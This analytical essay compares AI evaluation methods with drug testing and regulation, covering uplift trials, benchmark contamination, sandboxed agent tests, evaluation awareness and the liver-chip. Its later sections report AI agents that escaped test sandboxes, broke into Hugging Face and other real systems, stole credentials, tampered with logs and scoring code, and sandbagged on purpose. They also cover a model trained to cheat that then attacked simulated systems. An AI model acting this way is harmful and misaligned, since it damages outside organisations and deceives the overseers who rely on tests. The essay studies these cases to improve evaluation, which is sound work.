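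The gain may shrink again when the software reaches the public. Since mid-2025 the number of new apps has risen in most of the four marketplaces the team examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't risen in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them.

The developers chose when to adopt the tools, so some may have done so because they were about to start a busy project. The team tried to rule this out by running the same analysis on coding tools without AI. The team also had no direct measure of software quality and little information about software that companies write for their own use. These problems affect the size of the gains more than the pattern, since a busy project would tend to raise every number in the table.

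### Why failing a test doesn't prove that a model is safe

The same omissions can hide a dangerous ability. In one benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, common security flaws in which a program writes data outside the memory set aside for it. Another project then tested the same model without retraining it, but with better scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps. The model exploited 71% of the flaws on the first attempt and all of them when it had several attempts.

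Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, use this case to argue that a capability test gives only a lower bound on what a model can do. A model that fails may simply have lacked a suitable tool, enough attempts, a better prompt or extra training. Testers have no established way to tell when they have got the best performance a model can give.

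A developer who treats a model's failure on a capability test as evidence of safety relies on several assumptions. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Declare and Justify* that regulators should make companies state and defend these assumptions. One is that the testers have thought of every important way the model could cause harm. Another is that the tested task is a necessary step towards the harm, so a model that fails it couldn't cause the harm by another route. A third is that the testers have drawn out the model's full ability. The monkey study of TGN1412 failed on an assumption like the one about necessary steps, because the drug could cause a bad reaction in people without causing one in monkeys.

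These assumptions are easier to defend when the danger comes from people misusing a model. Testers then need to find only what an attacker could get the model to do, not everything it could ever do. A company can give its testers advantages that outsiders lack, such as a version without safety training or permission to train the model further on the dangerous task. But those advantages disappear if somebody steals the model's files or the company publishes them. When the danger comes from a model acting on its own, testers can't use human attackers as the standard, because the model may use abilities that no person has managed to bring out. It might also recognise the test and deliberately do badly.

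More recent work suggests that the problem has grown. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that developers now improve models a great deal after the initial training, partly by letting them use more computing power on each answer. A test that tightly limits computing power can therefore miss abilities that a customer with a larger budget would see. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) adds that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature, particularly for models whose abilities depend on the prompt, the connected tools and the other systems they work with.

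Barnett and Thiergart say that a failed attempt is not, on its own, strong evidence that an ability is missing. That seems right for a quick test, but a thorough one can still change the odds considerably. Suppose experts put the chance that a model has some dangerous ability at 30%. If the testers would find the ability 70% of the time when it exists, a failure to find it lowers the chance to about 11%. If they would find it only 5% of the time, the chance falls only to about 29%. But nobody knows how often a given team of testers would find an ability that exists, so a company can't honestly claim either figure for its own result.

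Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released new AI models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. This caution probably meant that some of the safeguards were unnecessary.

A lower bound also applies only to the task tested. The chatbots in the Oxford study named the right conditions in 95% of cases when they had the full scenario. That result was a lower bound on the models' ability, but not on how well people would do with their help.

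### Comparing people with and without AI

An uplift study includes the person using the AI, whom isolated capability tests leave out. Researchers randomly give some people access to AI, withhold it from others, and compare what the two groups achieve. The Oxford study used this design and found negative uplift for naming medical conditions, meaning that people with AI access did worse than those without it.

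Uplift can differ a lot between groups of people and kinds of tool. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined three randomised trials with 4,867 software developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company. Developers with an AI assistant that suggested code completed about 26% more tasks, though given the margin of error the increase could be anywhere from roughly 6% to 46%. Demirer and colleagues cite another randomised trial in which AI tools made experienced developers 19% less productive. A benchmark score for the coding model would not have shown that the effect could be either positive or negative.

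To test for dangerous abilities, researchers need harmless tasks that resemble the dangerous ones. Two trials published in early 2026 tested whether chatbots help novices with biology. In one, the research organisation Active Site had about 150 people with little laboratory experience work in a real one. Half could use the leading models of mid-2025, and the rest had only the internet. Very few people in either group completed the core series of tasks, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. The people with chatbots did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, but those differences could also have been due to chance.

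The other trial, by a team that included researchers from the AI company Scale AI and the biosecurity group SecureBio, gave novices biology problems to solve on a computer. Those with AI were about four times as accurate as those without it. The models alone often did better still, as in the Oxford study.

Together, the trials suggest that a model's help with written problems may not carry over to hands-on laboratory work. A model can explain a procedure correctly to someone who then contaminates the sample or doesn't notice that the cells look unhealthy. A company that relied only on written tests could therefore have overestimated how much its model would help a novice there.

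The laboratory result doesn't establish that the models were harmless, though. If 5% of people succeed without AI, a trial needs about 430 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling to 10%. Active Site's trial had fewer than 100 in each. Novices who volunteer for a study may also be less persistent than someone who wants to cause harm, and a skilled biologist might get more help from the same chatbot. An uplift study's context of use is therefore limited to the kind of people, the task and the models in the trial, and the models are often out of date by the time the results appear.

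### Leaked questions and training for the test

When test questions leak into a model's training text, which is called contamination, the model can answer them from memory. Contamination can change how models rank as well as raise their scores.

Suppose one model can correctly answer 60% of unfamiliar questions, but 40% of a test has leaked into its training text and it has memorised those answers. It will score 76% (all of the leaked questions and 60% of the rest). A better model that can answer 70% of unfamiliar questions and has seen none of the test will score 70%. A customer who picked the higher scorer would get the worse model. The leak has reduced the test's predictive validity.

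Contamination also makes a success weaker evidence of ability, because the model may have memorised the answer. In safety tests, it can make a model look more or less dangerous than it is, depending on what has leaked. A model that has memorised answers to questions about dangerous biology may cause a false alarm by looking more capable than it is. If a model has instead learned to refuse the exact hostile prompts in a test, it may pass and then answer the same request when it is worded differently.

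Keeping test questions secret doesn't stop developers from training a model for a particular kind of test. Hong and colleagues compare this to a school that teaches its students to pass the SAT, the American college entrance exam. A developer might train a model on thousands of automatically marked programming exercises until it becomes very good at writing code that passes automatic marking. Its score on a new test of the same type would rise even if no questions had leaked, and some of the improvement would be real. But the model might still write code that other programmers find hard to maintain, if the marking never checked for that.

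Drug companies that choose compounds by their score on one assay (a single laboratory test) have the same problem as when they screened for antibiotics against isolated bacterial proteins. The harder they select for binding, the more likely they are to end up with compounds whose advantages matter only in the assay. The comparison works well for AI models trained towards a test, but less well for models that have seen leaked questions, because a molecule can't memorise an assay. Repeating the assay with a fresh batch of the same protein will give much the same result, but a model that memorised the old questions may score very differently on new ones.

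One way to avoid leaks is to build a test around something too new for the model to have seen. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked recent models to invent a training technique as good as one in a research paper that the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the improvement in the paper, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. But the low score doesn't show how much contamination had inflated other results, because inventing a technique is much harder than answering most test questions.

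Benchmarks have problems besides leaks. According to Mantell and Stewart, Epoch reviewed eight benchmarks in October 2026, rated one as verified and three as flawed, and couldn't get enough information to judge the other four.

### What isolated tests are good for

Isolated tests are still worth running because they are quick and can be repeated exactly, which are some of the same reasons drug companies screen compounds in dishes. Bean and colleagues ran each of their ten scenarios 60 times on each model, for 1,800 runs in all. A developer could do the same with every new version and know that a change in the score didn't come from a different group of users. That makes these tests particularly good at showing that an update has damaged an ability the previous version had.

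Cost is a weaker argument than it is for drugs. The Oxford team paid its participants £2.25 each, or about £2,900 for all 1,298, and collected the responses in under eight weeks. Staff time and the doctors' work would have added to the cost, but a company that can afford to train a large model can afford many studies of this size. Trials that need a laboratory or follow patients for years cost much more.

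Isolated tests are most valuable when a result in one direction is enough to make a decision. A failure is often enough when the question is whether a model is useful. If a medical chatbot can't name the right condition even with a complete description of the symptoms, there is little point in recruiting 1,298 people to see whether they can get the right answer from it. Abrol and colleagues gave funders similar advice about paying for studies of outcomes. When the question is whether a model is dangerous, the decisive result is a success. Once GPT-4 Turbo had exploited the security flaws in a test, a company didn't need a trial with real criminals to know that it should guard against that ability. But the original 5% score would have been a poor reason to leave the safeguards out.

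## What do sandboxed agent tests add, and how can they mislead?

Unlike a wrong answer to an exam question, a wrong step by an agent can delete a file or charge a customer twice, and the agent then takes its next step with that damage already done. Testers therefore put agents in a sandbox with copies of the things they could harm, and record everything the agents do.

### How a sandboxed test works

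Suppose the developer of the imaginary office assistant wants to know whether it can handle refunds. The testers build an imitation company with a mailbox, a customer database and a payment program that moves no real money. They tell the assistant to find a customer who paid twice and return the extra payment. They give it tools to read mail, search the database and issue refunds, and a written policy that any refund over £200 needs a manager's approval. They also limit its steps, time and computing cost.

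The assistant then works in a loop. The model writes some reasoning and calls a tool, the sandbox returns a result or an error message, and the model uses that response to choose the next step. The run ends when the assistant submits its work or reaches a limit. A grading program checks whether the right customer got the right amount, or a second AI model judges the result if the task has no single correct outcome. The log is the full record of instructions, reasoning, actions and grading.

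A fixed question could ask whether a £300 refund needs approval, and the assistant would probably get it right. Only a sandbox run shows what it does when the manager doesn't reply. A run also shows whether the assistant recovers from an error and what else it changes along the way. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) mention customer service agents that refunded or charged more than double the correct amount. They also point out that a coding agent can fail a task by making a small typing error or by deleting a whole branch of a project, and that each counts as one failure in the final score.

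### What the logs reveal about the scores

Most agent benchmarks publish only the share of tasks an agent passed. Kirgis and colleagues read hundreds of logs, compared their findings with reports from other testing organisations, and found that some scores were too high and others too low.

| What the logs revealed | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Agents found the answers on blogs or in a published copy of the test | Too high |
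| Agents copied a fix from a later version of the same project | Too high |
| Agents changed the scoring code so that it reported success | Too high |
| The sandbox lacked a tool that the agent needed | Too low |
| A model refused the task, and the grader counted this as a lack of ability | Too low |
| A scoring bug marked down Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% too low |

Their most detailed example is τ-Bench Airline, a test of customer service agents with 50 tasks. An AI model plays the customer, and the agent must look up and change bookings while following the airline's policy. The usual measure is the share of tasks on which an agent succeeds in all five attempts. This is much stricter than an ordinary pass rate, since an agent that succeeded 90% of the time on every task would score only 59% (0.9^5).

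Across 13 models, the agents' average score on the 50 tasks was 20.8%. To find faulty tasks, the team looked for ones that nearly every agent failed and ones on which the more capable agents did worse. It asked AI models whether the grading was right, then checked each task by hand. Half of the tasks were faulty. In nine, the official answer conflicted with the airline's policy, eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading. The average score on the 25 sound tasks was 40.0%, which implies that the agents scored less than 2% on the faulty ones.

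Some of that rise was inevitable, because the team began with the tasks that had the lowest success rates, and dropping the hardest half of any test raises the scores. The result therefore depends on whether those 25 tasks were faulty, not just difficult. Cuadron and colleagues had already found many of the same faults in a separate analysis, which is some evidence that the tasks were faulty.

The corrected score still didn't show how often an agent gives in to a customer who wants something the policy forbids. In 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer keeps pressing for a forbidden refund, credit or upgrade. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had about the same score on the benchmark, but GPT-4 Turbo gave in roughly four times as often. Both are old models and 13 tasks aren't many, but an airline that chose between them by their scores wouldn't have known about this difference.

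A single log can be so long that another AI model has to read it, and that model makes mistakes too. Kirgis and colleagues reply that spotting a particular behaviour in a log is far easier than acting sensibly over thousands of steps. This is convincing when the model is checking whether an agent deleted a database, but less so when it has to judge whether a clever shortcut was cheating.

### A claim is only as strong as its weakest necessary evidence

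Even a complete and accurate log records only what happened inside the sandbox. *AI Sandboxes*, a June 2026 paper by Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo of Fujitsu, presents a framework that limits what testers may conclude from the log about real use. The framework divides a sandbox into eight parts, which the table applies to the office assistant.

| Part of the sandbox | For the office assistant |
|---|---|
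| System under test | The assistant |
| Environment | The imitation mailbox, database and payment program |
| Boundary | The barriers to real payments and the internet |
| Inputs the testers control | Tasks, planted errors and hostile messages |
| Monitors | Software that records each action |
| Interventions | A way to stop the run |
| Preserved records | Logs, settings and software versions |
| Remaining risk | Harm that could still get past the boundary, and conditions nobody tested |

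Testers then grade the evidence on up to 15 dimensions, such as how completely the monitors record events and whether somebody else could repeat the test. The grades are Strong, Moderate, Weak and Absent, and evidence too unclear to grade counts as Absent. For any particular claim, only some dimensions are necessary, meaning that a failure in any one of them would be enough to invalidate the argument. The rule is:

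highest grade a claim can have = lowest grade among its necessary dimensions

In one of the framework's worked examples, a developer tests a tool-using agent in WebArena, a set of imitation websites, and ToolSandbox, a set of simulated tools that keep track of changes. The agent completes most of its tasks, and the developer wants to claim that it is safe to use with people's real accounts.

| Evidence needed for the claim | Grade |
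|---|---|
| Complete records of each run | Strong |
| Ability to repeat the test | Strong |
| Tests with hostile instructions hidden in material the agent reads | Weak |
| A match with real consequences, including irreversible ones | Weak |
| Proof that permission limits hold on real accounts | Absent |

The claim therefore gets the grade Absent, however many tasks the agent completed. Proving that the permission limits work would raise the grade only to Weak, because two other necessary dimensions would still be Weak. The developer can still say that the agent completed these tasks with the tools and permissions it had in the sandbox. This narrower claim amounts to a context of use, and the claim drawn from TeGenero's monkey study needed the same narrowing.

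The rule sets a ceiling and doesn't estimate how likely a claim is to be true. If a claim needs three independent assumptions to hold, and each has an 80% chance, the chance that all three hold is only 51%, which is lower than the 80% for the weakest assumption. Singh and colleagues say that the grades aren't probabilities and that a full set of Strong grades doesn't prove a claim. The grades also rest on judgment. A developer will get a better grade by leaving an awkward dimension off the list of necessary ones, and the framework forbids this omission but can't prevent it. Nobody has yet checked whether claims with higher grades are true more often.

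### Agents that reached real systems

In the summer of 2026, AI companies and outside testers discovered that some of their own sandboxes had lacked effective containment. In the example, evidence of such containment is graded Absent.

The most serious case was at OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was testing several models' hacking ability that July, with reduced safeguards to measure what they could do. The agents bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. At Hugging Face they obtained some private data and login credentials and copied some private test material into a public dataset. They also gained full control of a research computing cluster at OpenAI. OpenAI says the incident did not affect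 its customers' data or its products. The company quarantined the model that was mainly responsible and delayed some of its most advanced training.

The agents were mostly trying to cheat on the test. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These 198 made up 22% of the test, but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the incident. The agents rarely gave up on these tasks and tried increasingly risky ways to get the answers. A test designer might leave an impossible task in because it lowers every model's score equally, but it can also lead agents to take such risks.

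A team at OpenAI noticed some forbidden internet access in late May, but the company didn't understand its significance until July. Logs may not always be a reliable record of such behaviour, since an outside investigation found that agents had tried to tamper with them (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

OpenAI's first disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, models had broken into the systems of three organisations. In the worst case, the model obtained credentials and reached several hundred rows of data in a company's live database. In another, a model published a harmful software package that ran on 15 real computers. Neither of the two organisations Anthropic had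 managed to contact had noticed anything. The instructions said that there was no internet connection, but a setup mistake had left one open, so these models didn't have to defeat any barrier.

The sandboxes belonged to Irregular, an outside testing company. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that one of its models attacked a real website during a test at Irregular, also because of a connection left open by mistake.

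The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) deliberately gave agents internet access for a hacking challenge, which it ran 122 times. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unapproved action against real people or organisations, with 19 such actions in total. OpenAI says that two involved its model GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involved models from another company. About 8% of runs had a problem, so a tester who ran the challenge only 20 times would have had roughly an 18% chance of seeing nothing wrong.

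Anthropic paused its outside hacking tests and drew up new rules before restarting them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says testers should normally cut the sandbox off from the internet and check that it is cut off before every evaluation. They should have the model try to escape under close supervision before the real test begins, and confirm that each task has a solution. Software should watch each run and stop it if the agent leaves the permitted area. The prompt should tell the model not to use the internet, rather than that there is no internet, because if that claim turns out to be false, the model has no instruction against going online.

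### Making a sandbox realistic

Precautions such as sealing the sandbox and telling the agent which systems to leave alone make tests safer but less like real use. UK AISI had left internet access on so that agents could download tools, as a human attacker would. Testers can't see what an agent would do with that access if the sandbox is sealed, and a criminal wouldn't tell an agent to avoid certain systems.

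A second AI model can restore some of the realism by imitating the outside world. When the agent calls a tool, the second model writes the response the real tool would probably have given, and nothing outside the sandbox changes. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tried this at OpenAI with about 120,000 coding sessions by the company's staff. They showed a judge, also an AI model, a real and a simulated ending to the same session and asked which was real. At first, the judge picked the simulated ending as real only 11.6% of the time. The team then gave the imitating model the original session, a copy of the code from that time, examples of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services. With these additions, the judge picked the simulated ending 49.5% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing.

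That is a big improvement, but the judge and the imitating model were both versions of GPT-5.4, so a more capable model might still notice differences. A simulated response can also look realistic but be wrong. If the simulated payment program reports a successful refund where the real one would have frozen the account, the log will look normal and the test will miss the harm.

### Telling a test from real use

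An unrealistic sandbox can also make it easier for a model to detect that it is being tested. Evaluation awareness is this ability to detect a test, together with any resulting change in the model's behaviour. It has no close counterpart in drug testing before human trials, because a compound in a dish acts the same way whether or not anyone is observing it. People in a drug trial know they are in one, but this is true of both the treatment and placebo groups, so the comparison between them is still fair. The Volkswagen scandal is a closer precedent. The company programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and pollute less during them. Volkswagen did this deliberately, but a language model may learn to distinguish tests from real use without anyone intending it.

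Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways, using real ChatGPT conversations and a mix of ordinary tests. The tests included maths problems, coding tasks and alignment tests, which check whether a model deceives or cheats. First, a separate copy of GPT-5.2 read each complete transcript and judged whether it came from a test. Second, a monitor searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test. Third, another monitor looked for "metagaming", which is reasoning about how somebody will grade or oversee the work.

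| Measure | Ordinary tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| A separate copy, when asked, says it is a test | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| The model's reasoning says it is in an alignment test | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |
| The model's reasoning considers grading or oversight | 0.84–76.0% | 0.12% |

GPT-5.2 recognised nearly all of the tests when asked, and wrongly labelled about one real conversation in 19 as a test. It relied mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style wording or a request for a file called "solution". Many of its mistakes about real conversations were understandable, because the users were trying out the model's abilities or asking for homework help.

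The figures of 98.9–100% come from a copy of GPT-5.2 that had the whole transcript and was asked a direct question. The model taking the test had neither, so the figures don't show that it was thinking about being tested in nearly every run. It mentioned an alignment test unprompted far less often, but that rate may understate its awareness, since a model can respond to a clue without writing about it.

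How misleading a test could be depends heavily on how test recognition is measured. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of conversations when it sees no sign of a test, and never when it does. If it recognises tests as well as the separate copy did, it will misbehave in about 0.95% of real conversations but at most 0.011% of tests, a rate at least 86 times lower. If it recognises only the 26.8% of tests in which it would say so, and almost no real conversations, it will misbehave in about 0.73% of tests, which is close to the nearly 1% in real conversations. Running more tests of the same kind wouldn't correct either error.

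Whether a model recognises a test also matters more for some tests than for others. A model that recognises a maths competition still has to solve the problems, so it can distort the result only by doing worse on purpose. In an honesty test, it could behave well only until the test ends.

More natural test material gives a model fewer clues that it is being tested. In deployment simulation, a developer replays real past conversations and has a new model write the next reply. Williams and colleagues found that, with this method, all three measures were within a factor of 2.6 of their rates in real use. They also used the method to forecast how often models would misbehave after release.

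### Does recognition change behaviour?

A model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour, so researchers need evidence about what it does next to determine whether recognition matters.

Some of that evidence is in the model's reasoning. Kirgis and colleagues cite 2025 research by Schoen and colleagues on OpenAI's model o3. In one run, o3 reasoned that a high score in physics would bring a penalty, so it should answer incorrectly on purpose. In another, it considered underperforming but answered honestly. These examples show that a model can plan to distort its score and that it doesn't always follow such a plan, but they don't show how often either happens.

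The 2026 evidence from OpenAI is broader but less direct. Williams and colleagues report that when GPT-5.2 mentioned being in an alignment test or reasoned about grading, this seemed to affect its decisions more often in alignment tests than in simulated deployment. That finding depends on a judgment about the model's reasoning, which may not reveal the real cause of a decision.

The Hugging Face incident is a clearer case of agents acting on beliefs about a test. Many of the agents already had the answers they needed. But they had read about a public version of the test that also checked how an agent found the answer, so they kept attacking Hugging Face for days. OpenAI's version had no such check, and the extra effort didn't raise their scores.

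In Anthropic's incidents, the belief that everything was a test seems to have made models behave worse, whereas people usually worry that a model will behave better when it recognises a test. Early in its run, Mythos 5 noted that publishing the harmful package would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but it then persuaded itself that the internet it had reached was simulated and went ahead. An unreleased research model stopped its attack once it had worked out that its target was real. The older Opus 4.7 did not stop, although it eventually recognised in all four of its runs that the system was real. In two of those runs, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

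A model that recognises a test could look safer or more dangerous than it is. Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from its incidents, since three models faced three different situations. A proper experiment would give the same model the same task many times and change only the clues about whether the task is real. In August 2026, Anthropic said it was running tests like this and examining the models' internal activity. A change in the rate of harmful actions would show that recognition affects behaviour, while no change would show only that those clues didn't matter for that task.

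### Why good behaviour is hard to interpret

Evaluation awareness is only one reason an agent can do better on a test without becoming trustworthy. Suppose a developer catches its office assistant giving false reports, retrains it, and then finds fewer of them. The assistant may have become more honest, or better at hiding its lies, or honest only when somebody is likely to check.

The balance of power between people and a model also changes after a test. During testing, people can shut the model down or retrain it. If they later give many copies of it control over important systems, its good behaviour under supervision may be a poor guide to how it behaves unsupervised. Testers can't safely recreate that situation, because a realistic test would mean giving the copies real control.

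AI safety researchers can also only study existing models, which may be too weak to show the behaviour they fear from later ones. Some have compared this to studying medicine using only laboratory mice. The comparison fit better a few years ago, when models could hardly deceive anyone over a long task. The incidents of 2026 gave researchers real examples of agents cheating, coordinating and breaking into other systems, so for those behaviours they no longer have to guess what a more capable model might do. But future models may be far more capable than people, and even a perfect understanding of today's models might not carry over to them.

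### Models trained to misbehave

In biology, a model organism is a species that researchers study in place of another. AI researchers have borrowed the term for models they deliberately train to misbehave, to find out how the behaviour arises and whether their tests can detect it. These models are AI research's closest equivalent to an animal with an induced disease.

In 2026, Anthropic investigated a possible cause of that summer's incidents. During part of training, a model attempts tasks in practice environments and receives a reward for success. Some environments are faulty and reward a model for cheating. Anthropic suspected that such rewards teach a model to pursue a high score by any available means, so it trained a large model on 80 real environments in which models had cheated or could have.

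The team then tested the cheating-trained model in simulated situations, some resembling the incidents at OpenAI and UK AISI, with another AI model imitating all the tools. It tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack other simulated systems. It would also tamper with its own reward, and would give advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader. In the same hacking simulations, the model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less.

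An induced fault may not resemble a natural one. The SOD1 mouse has many copies of a faulty gene, and Anthropic's model also had a very high dose, since all 80 of its training environments rewarded cheating or could have. When the company checked its normal training that spring, it flagged just over 10% of environments, and not all of those for cheating. High doses can produce effects that lower ones don't, as saccharin did in rats. The experiment also took place entirely in simulations, so it can't show how often the model would attack a real system.

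Anthropic's method answers some of this criticism. The team trained the model in faulty environments from its own training process, and the attacks followed without anyone writing in a harmful goal or teaching the model to attack. Comparison with the same model before this training makes it likely that the training caused the change. The model was also closer to the models Anthropic sells than a mouse is to a patient, since it was of the same general kind and a mouse is a different species. Researchers could test the effect of dose by training several copies with different shares of faulty environments. If misbehaviour appeared only at 100%, the result would matter much less for ordinary training than if it appeared at 10%.

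A deliberately bad model is also useful for checking the tests themselves, because testers know the right answer in advance. They rarely know whether an ordinary model that passed was safe. If a safety test passes a model that researchers trained to cheat, the test has failed in at least one case. Catching that model is weaker evidence that the test works. If researchers always plant a fault that appears in response to a simple trigger, a tool that searches for simple triggers will find it every time and may miss a fault that arose in some other way. The experiment on mice with human liver cells had a similar limitation, since it covered only two drugs. A harder check would use many models with different faults, mix them with normal ones, and give them to testers who don't know which are which.

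## How can anyone check whether a test predicts later behaviour?

Drug researchers can already run this kind of blind check. Many old drugs have known effects in patients, so a laboratory with a new test can collect some that injured people and some that didn't, hide the names from its staff, and count how many the test classifies correctly.

### A liver on a chip

In *Performance assessment and economic analysis of a human Liver-Chip for predictive toxicology*, Ewart, Apostolou and colleagues (2022) did this with 870 liver-chips. Each chip is a small piece of clear, flexible plastic with two fine channels separated by a porous membrane. Human liver cells grow in one channel and three other types of cell found in the liver grow in the other, while fluid flows past them. Emulate, a company in Boston, makes the chips and employs many of the researchers who wrote the study.

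A consortium of drug companies had published a list for judging tests like this one, built around seven pairs of chemically similar drugs. In each pair, one drug damages the liver and the other is milder or harmless. The team tested 27 drugs, including all seven pairs, five more drugs linked to liver damage, and eight that had injured patients' livers after passing the usual animal tests. The people who dosed the chips and analysed the results didn't know which drug was which. After up to a week, they looked for a fall in albumin (a protein that healthy liver cells make), a rise in an enzyme that doctors use as a sign of liver damage, and visible injury.

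A test's sensitivity is the share of harmful drugs it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless drugs it clears. The chip's published sensitivity is 87% and its specificity is 100%, but both figures come from only the 18 of 27 drugs that the team tested on cells from two donors. The table compares these figures with the results from one donor and with an older test that uses small clusters of liver cells.

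| Test | Harmful drugs flagged | Harmless drugs cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Chip, two donors, 18 drugs | 13 of 15 (87%) | 3 of 3 |
| Chip, one donor, 27 drugs | 17 of 22 (77%) | 5 of 5 |
| Cell clusters | 9 of 19 (47%) | 3 of 3 |

The chip detected the toxicity of the hepatitis drug fialuridine, which tests in four animal species had missed. Albumin production fell by half at concentrations below the peak level in patients' blood, while the harmless drug paired with fialuridine had no such effect even at 300 times the peak level.

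The 100% specificity is weak evidence because it rests on only three harmless drugs. A test that wrongly flagged a third of all harmless drugs would still clear three out of three about 30% of the time. The team also chose the cut-off between "toxic" and "safe" after seeing the results, picking the one that caught the most harmful drugs without any false alarms, which guaranteed perfect specificity. With a cut-off from earlier research on cell clusters and a simpler calculation of the dose, the chip caught 12 of the 15 harmful drugs (80%). The 87% sensitivity is also uncertain, with a margin of error from about 62% to 96%.

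The scores also depend on which drugs count as harmful. The consortium had listed pioglitazone as the milder partner of troglitazone, but the team's severity scale puts it among the harmful drugs, so the team counted it as a success when the chip flagged it. If pioglitazone had counted as harmless, the chip would have cleared only three of the four harmless drugs. Levofloxacin, the milder partner in another pair, also counted as harmful, so the chip's failure to flag it was scored as a miss. But levofloxacin injures the liver in fewer than one patient in a million, so the negative result may have been correct.

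The chip detected most of the harmful drugs in the study, all of which had passed animal testing. That is a good reason to use the chip alongside animal tests, but it doesn't show that the chip is better overall, because the study included no drugs that had failed animal tests.

Ewart and colleagues overstate their findings when they say that a toxic result on the chip means a roughly 87% chance of harm in people. The chip flags about 87% of harmful drugs, which doesn't mean that 87% of the drugs it flags are harmful. If 10% of a company's compounds were harmful and the chip's true specificity were 90%, only about half of the compounds it flagged would be harmful.

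### What regulators accept

In the United States, a company can ask the FDA to "qualify" a new test for a stated context of use. If the agency agrees, any developer may use the test for that purpose. In September 2024, the FDA accepted the liver-chip into the first of three steps (FDA, 2024). The proposed context of use is narrow. A company would use the chip to assess whether its new drug has a lower, similar or higher risk of liver damage than another drug of the same class.

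The 2022 study supports this narrow use better than the general one. In all seven pairs, the more harmful drug damaged the cells at a lower multiple of its usual level in patients than the less harmful drug did. This would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. The result doesn't depend on a cut-off that the team chose afterwards.

The law has changed faster than the evidence. Soheili and colleagues describe how Congress ended the federal requirement for animal testing in December 2022, and how the FDA published a plan in April 2025 to reduce such testing, starting with antibody drugs. Nexithon Technologies' *FDA Renamed 'Animal' Out of the Rulebook. Now Comes the Hard Part* (2026) reports, citing FDA figures, that a typical antibody programme uses 144 monkeys or other primates at up to $50,000 each. At that maximum price, the animals would cost about $7 million.

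In September 2026, the FDA (2026) replaced "animal tests" with "nonclinical tests" throughout the relevant regulations. It also published 25 examples of non-animal methods in drug reviews. But it did not ban animal studies or change the standard of evidence, so a company with a new method still has to show that the method works.

The FDA's *General Considerations for the Use of New Approach Methodologies in Drug Development* (2026), a non-binding draft, covers how a company might check whether a test predicts later behaviour. According to the FDA's announcement, it has four principles: a company should define the context of use, and show that the method is relevant to human biology, that its results are reliable and repeatable, and that they would help with the regulator's decision.

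A method doesn't have to be qualified before anyone uses it. Hogan Lovells' *FDA draft guidance operationalizes animal testing phaseout*, a law firm's summary, explains that qualification concerns a tool's general reliability, while validation establishes that it is accurate and relevant for one specific use. Xtalks' *FDA Sets Framework for Non-Animal Methods in Preclinical Testing* adds that the FDA doesn't require full validation either, if the data are reliable and relevant to the question being asked. A company can therefore submit liver-chip data for one drug without waiting for the FDA to qualify the chip.

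That helps, because qualification is slow. None of the programme's tools had qualified by January 2026, according to FDA figures cited by IntuitionLabs, a software vendor that tracks the programme. Emulate submitted its full application for the liver-chip in September 2026, according to Medical Design & Development's *Emulate Advances Human Liver-Chip as Drug Development Tool* (2026), and the decision was still pending in October. The FDA has also accepted a computer model of the liver built with AI into the first step.

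Animal tests have mostly not been examined this way. The FDA says that several validated non-animal methods have predicted human responses better than "unvalidated animal models". A regulator that demands strong evidence only for new tests may keep an older, worse one in use. But the Academy of Medical Sciences' *Transforming translation* cites a 2026 British review that found most of the country's new laboratory models need a lot more work before companies or regulators can use them routinely. Participants at the academy's meeting asked companies to share data on failed compounds and trials, because model developers have too few known outcomes to check their models against.

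### When nobody can measure validity directly

For many tests, researchers can't find even 27 drugs with known outcomes. Scannell and colleagues argue that companies should still estimate a test's predictive validity, since even a rough estimate can improve a decision that would otherwise be based on habit.

One proposal is to break the question into parts and use a scorecard. Evaluators would ask whether a laboratory model shares the biology that matters in patients, whether researchers dose and measure as they would in a clinical trial, and whether the experiments are properly randomised, blinded and large enough. They would also state the test's "domain of validity", meaning the kinds of drug and patient for which its results are credible. For Alzheimer's disease, an expert would need several weeks to prepare the scorecard and another week or two to apply it to each rodent model.

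For decades, cancer laboratories used fast-growing cell lines to test drugs that kill dividing cells. Researchers had known since the 1960s that these drugs work better against fast-growing cancers, and growth rates vary widely. Some blood cancers double in size every one to four days, while some colon cancers take ten weeks or more. The drugs chosen through these tests cured some childhood leukaemias but did little for most patients with advanced cancer. An evaluator who considered the tests' domain of validity could have predicted this pattern without running a trial.

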